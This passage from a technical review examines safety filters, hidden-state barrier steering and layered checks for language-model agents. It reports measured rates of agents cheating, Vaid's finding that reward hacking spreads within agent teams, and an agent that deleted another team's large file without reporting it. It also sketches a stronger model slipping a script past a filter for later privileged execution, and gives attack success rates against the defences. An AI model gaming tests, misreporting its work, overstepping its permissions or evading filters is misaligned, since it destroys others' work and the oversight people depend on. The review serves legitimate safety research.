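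Passing the test does not establish that the assumption holds, because the test covers only pairs that occur often in the logs and only one kind of dependence. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, the data were spread so thinly that no pairs in the grid could be tested.

Adding Tη/2 to a T-step bound allows for some remaining dependence on history, just as it does for an error in the kernel. Here η is the largest L1 distance between the next-state probabilities that different histories produce. The measured distance in the file system was 0.08, which chance alone could easily produce. An η of that size would add 40 percentage points to a ten-step bound, and the 0.14 measured in the grid would make a 16-step bound vacuous. Keeping the allowance to one point over ten steps requires an η of 0.002, which is far too small to detect with these logs. The true effect on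 the risk may be much smaller than the allowance, and it is zero if no listed outcome leads to harm.

The experiments are small, with runs of 10 to 16 steps and models far weaker than those of late 2026. The theorem covers any controller, including stronger models, but a stronger model might find a way to cause harm that the facts do not record. For instance, it could write an innocent-looking script in an ordinary directory, which the filter would permit, and a scheduled job could later run that script with full permissions.

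### Barriers inside the model

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the state from inside the language model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and as it does so, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The paper's method, BarrierSteer, treats the hidden state at one layer as the state of the system and each token as a step.

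A small neural network b learns where the unsafe set lies from responses labelled safe or unsafe, using the hidden state recorded at every token. All the tokens of an unsafe response count as unsafe, even if the harmful part comes only at the end. The network is trained to output non-negative values on the safe hidden states and negative values on the unsafe ones.

While the model writes, BarrierSteer checks b at each token. If b is negative, it replaces the hidden state, using a control barrier function's condition. Let u be the change from the previous hidden state h′ to the new one h. BarrierSteer looks for the u closest to the model's own that satisfies

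$$\nabla b(h)\cdot u+\alpha\,b(h)\ge 0$$

and uses h′ + u in place of h. The constant α sets how strongly it corrects. A simple formula gives the answer, so a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 140 to 191 for an earlier method that had to search for it. BarrierSteer can also merge several barriers, for privacy and violence for instance, into one smooth function that is never above the lowest of them. On one small model, merging 14 barriers cut the rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%.

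The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful response.

| Model | Nine known attacks, without and with BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, without and with BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 |
| Ministral, 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 |

The nine known attacks were used in both training and testing, though the test used new harmful requests. The adaptive attack was not used in training and adjusts itself to the defence. Gemma's results show that a near-zero rate on familiar attacks can be a poor predictor of the rate on an unfamiliar one.

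Tran and colleagues report that the models kept their general abilities, and most of the scores support this, but Qwen2's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Steering Qwen2 more strongly, by raising α from 0.01 to 0.3, cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 1.3% but increased the share of harmless, suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused from 29% to 70%.

The theorem behind the method guarantees much less than a barrier certificate does. It shows that the corrected change satisfies the condition at that one token, if a straight-line approximation describes the hidden state's movement well enough. If α is 0.01 and the model itself causes no further movement, a violation would shrink by 1% per token and take about 69 tokens to halve. The theorem includes no probability or time horizon, so it does not bound the risk of a whole response. It also depends on b having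 learned the intended idea of safety, as Tran and colleagues say.

These experiments covered only written answers. For an agent with tools, b would also have to detect calls that cause harm even though their text is harmless, such as a call that deletes a file someone else needs.

### Three layers and dependent steps

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, argues that no single filter can be enough. Its example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot sets out, a user layer checks its plan against the instructions and the home's rules. An operational layer then checks current conditions and removes a room from the plan because a clinical procedure is under way there. While the robot moves, a functional layer stops it from hitting people, for instance with a control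 barrier function. Each layer guarantees, with some probability, what the next layer assumes.

Bensalem and colleagues argue for three stages of checks because the information for them arrives at different times. They are surely right that a check on the plan cannot account for a room that will close an hour later. But a filter that runs before every action has the instructions, the present conditions and the latest measurements together. They answer that such a filter rebuilds the three stages internally, which makes their claim true almost by definition. Baheri and Wei's filter checks both the user's confirmation and the current directory in one component, and an agent that only edits files has no movement for a functional layer to control. The argument supports checking at several times, but it does not show that the checks must be three separate components.

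Separate layers make the calculation easier to audit because engineers can measure each layer's failures on their own. If each of the three layers works on 99% of plans, at least 97% of plans are safe, however the failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues give a second lower bound that adds back the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but the printed formula is wrong because it can exceed the true probability of safety. If the layers always fail on the same 1% of plans, that probability is 99%, but the formula gives 97% plus three times 1%, or 100%. Adding back the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which in this example is exactly 99%.

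If the same language model does the checking in several layers, those layers are likely to fail together. Bensalem and colleagues say that shared failures make the bounds too cautious but not false. They are right if each layer guards against a different harm, but not if the designer relies on one layer to catch what another misses. Two checks that each miss 1% of harmful calls would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but up to 1% if they tend to miss the same calls.

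They also warn that the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, which invalidates the usual statistical bounds. Suppose 2% of runs contain an injected instruction that makes every step unsafe, and the other runs are safe. An analyst logs 100 runs of 100 steps each and sees no unsafe step, which would happen 13% of the time. If she treated the 10,000 steps as independent, she would claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of steps are unsafe, when the true figure is 2%. She has only 100 independent samples, because the steps in a run are either all safe or all unsafe.

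Dependence between steps is a narrower problem than the position paper suggests. Whole runs can be independent even when their steps are not, so the test with 299 clean runs still works. Baheri and Wei's limits also hold for dependent steps if the state captures the dependence. In the example, either the state would have to record whether the agent has read an injected instruction, or the filter would have to be safe whether or not it has.

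Bensalem and colleagues also argue that a language model's behaviour is non-stationary because it chooses tokens at random. But random choice alone does not have this effect, because a fixed model with fixed settings draws from the same distribution each time. Changing the model does make the behaviour non-stationary, and they accept that engineers must then measure their layers' probabilities again.

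### Measured misbehaviour and the allowance per step

A risk limit of 1% over 1,000 steps leaves a slack of at most 0.00001 per step. Nobody has measured the tendencies of current agents that finely, but several groups now count how often agents cheat. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the same test of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

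| Model | Cheated in one run | At least once in 10 runs | At least once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

The last two columns assume that runs are independent. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that agents meet such temptations many times a day, so the rate to aim for is close to zero.

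Suppose a 1,000-step task consists of 20 pieces of 50 steps, each as tempting as one of these scenarios. At 0.8% per piece, the lowest rate measured, the risk of at least one cheat is 15%. Keeping that risk to 1% would require a rate of 0.05% per piece, one-sixteenth as high. Spread over the 50 steps of a piece, 0.8% is about 0.00016 per step, or 16 times the allowed slack.

This conversion is rough because an average doesn't show how the risk varies between scenarios. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others. Someone whose work resembles that scenario would see at least one cheat in 89% of ten-run batches, and everyone else would see none.

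The rate also depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test but 11% on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) chains tasks together as a stand-in for longer runs and reports rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a language model read each run and judge whether the agent cheated at any point. The institute treats its figures as lower-bound estimates because the monitor can miss cases.

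Cheating can cause the permanent harm that Baheri and Wei's certificate covers, but it does not always do so. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report it. A filter could prevent this if its state recorded which files were in use. The bound would then be the same for a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs as for one that cheats in 62.8%, though the second would trigger the filter far more often. No simple fact about files or permissions records a false claim to have tested some code, so the measured rate may be the best evidence available for that kind of harm.

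### When other agents share the environment

Agents increasingly work in teams, and a teammate can change how an agent behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so.

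Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's earlier code and whether the tests had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was still empty, so they had no teammates' code to copy. A follow-up experiment traced the difference between teams and single agents to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

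From the second round on, any cheat that had passed the faulty test appeared in the file, marked as accepted, and every teammate could see it before submitting. An agent's choices could then depend on which of its teammates' cheats had passed.

A risk estimate from solo test runs therefore can't be relied on for the same model in a team, or even for the same model with one more sentence in its instructions. Baheri and Wei's bound still holds after such changes because it already assumes that the model picks the worst permitted call. It covers any controller, including an agent that learns to cheat from its teammates.

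The bound can also fail when an agent has teammates, because they act on the environment too. An agent may read a file, find it safe to overwrite, and write to it after a teammate has put something important there. In logs of solo runs, that write was harmless. With teammates present, the same state and tool call lead to harm with a different probability, so the certificate no longer describes the system.

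The theorem allows any rule for choosing the next call, so it also applies to a team of agents, treated as one controller, if their calls pass one at a time through a single filter and the state describes the shared environment. The horizon has to cover every agent's calls, so 16 agents making ten calls each need a horizon of 160 steps. The state also grows, because it must record which agent has confirmation for what. With four yes-or-no facts for each of 16 agents, there are 2^64 possible combinations, far too many for the recursion, so the engineer would have to find a few facts that describe the whole team.

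Bensalem and colleagues propose a further check that traces each message between agents back to a person authorised to give the instruction. This would stop an agent from acting on another agent's unauthorised instruction. It would not have stopped the cheating in Vaid's teams, because the shared file contained only code and test results, with no instructions.
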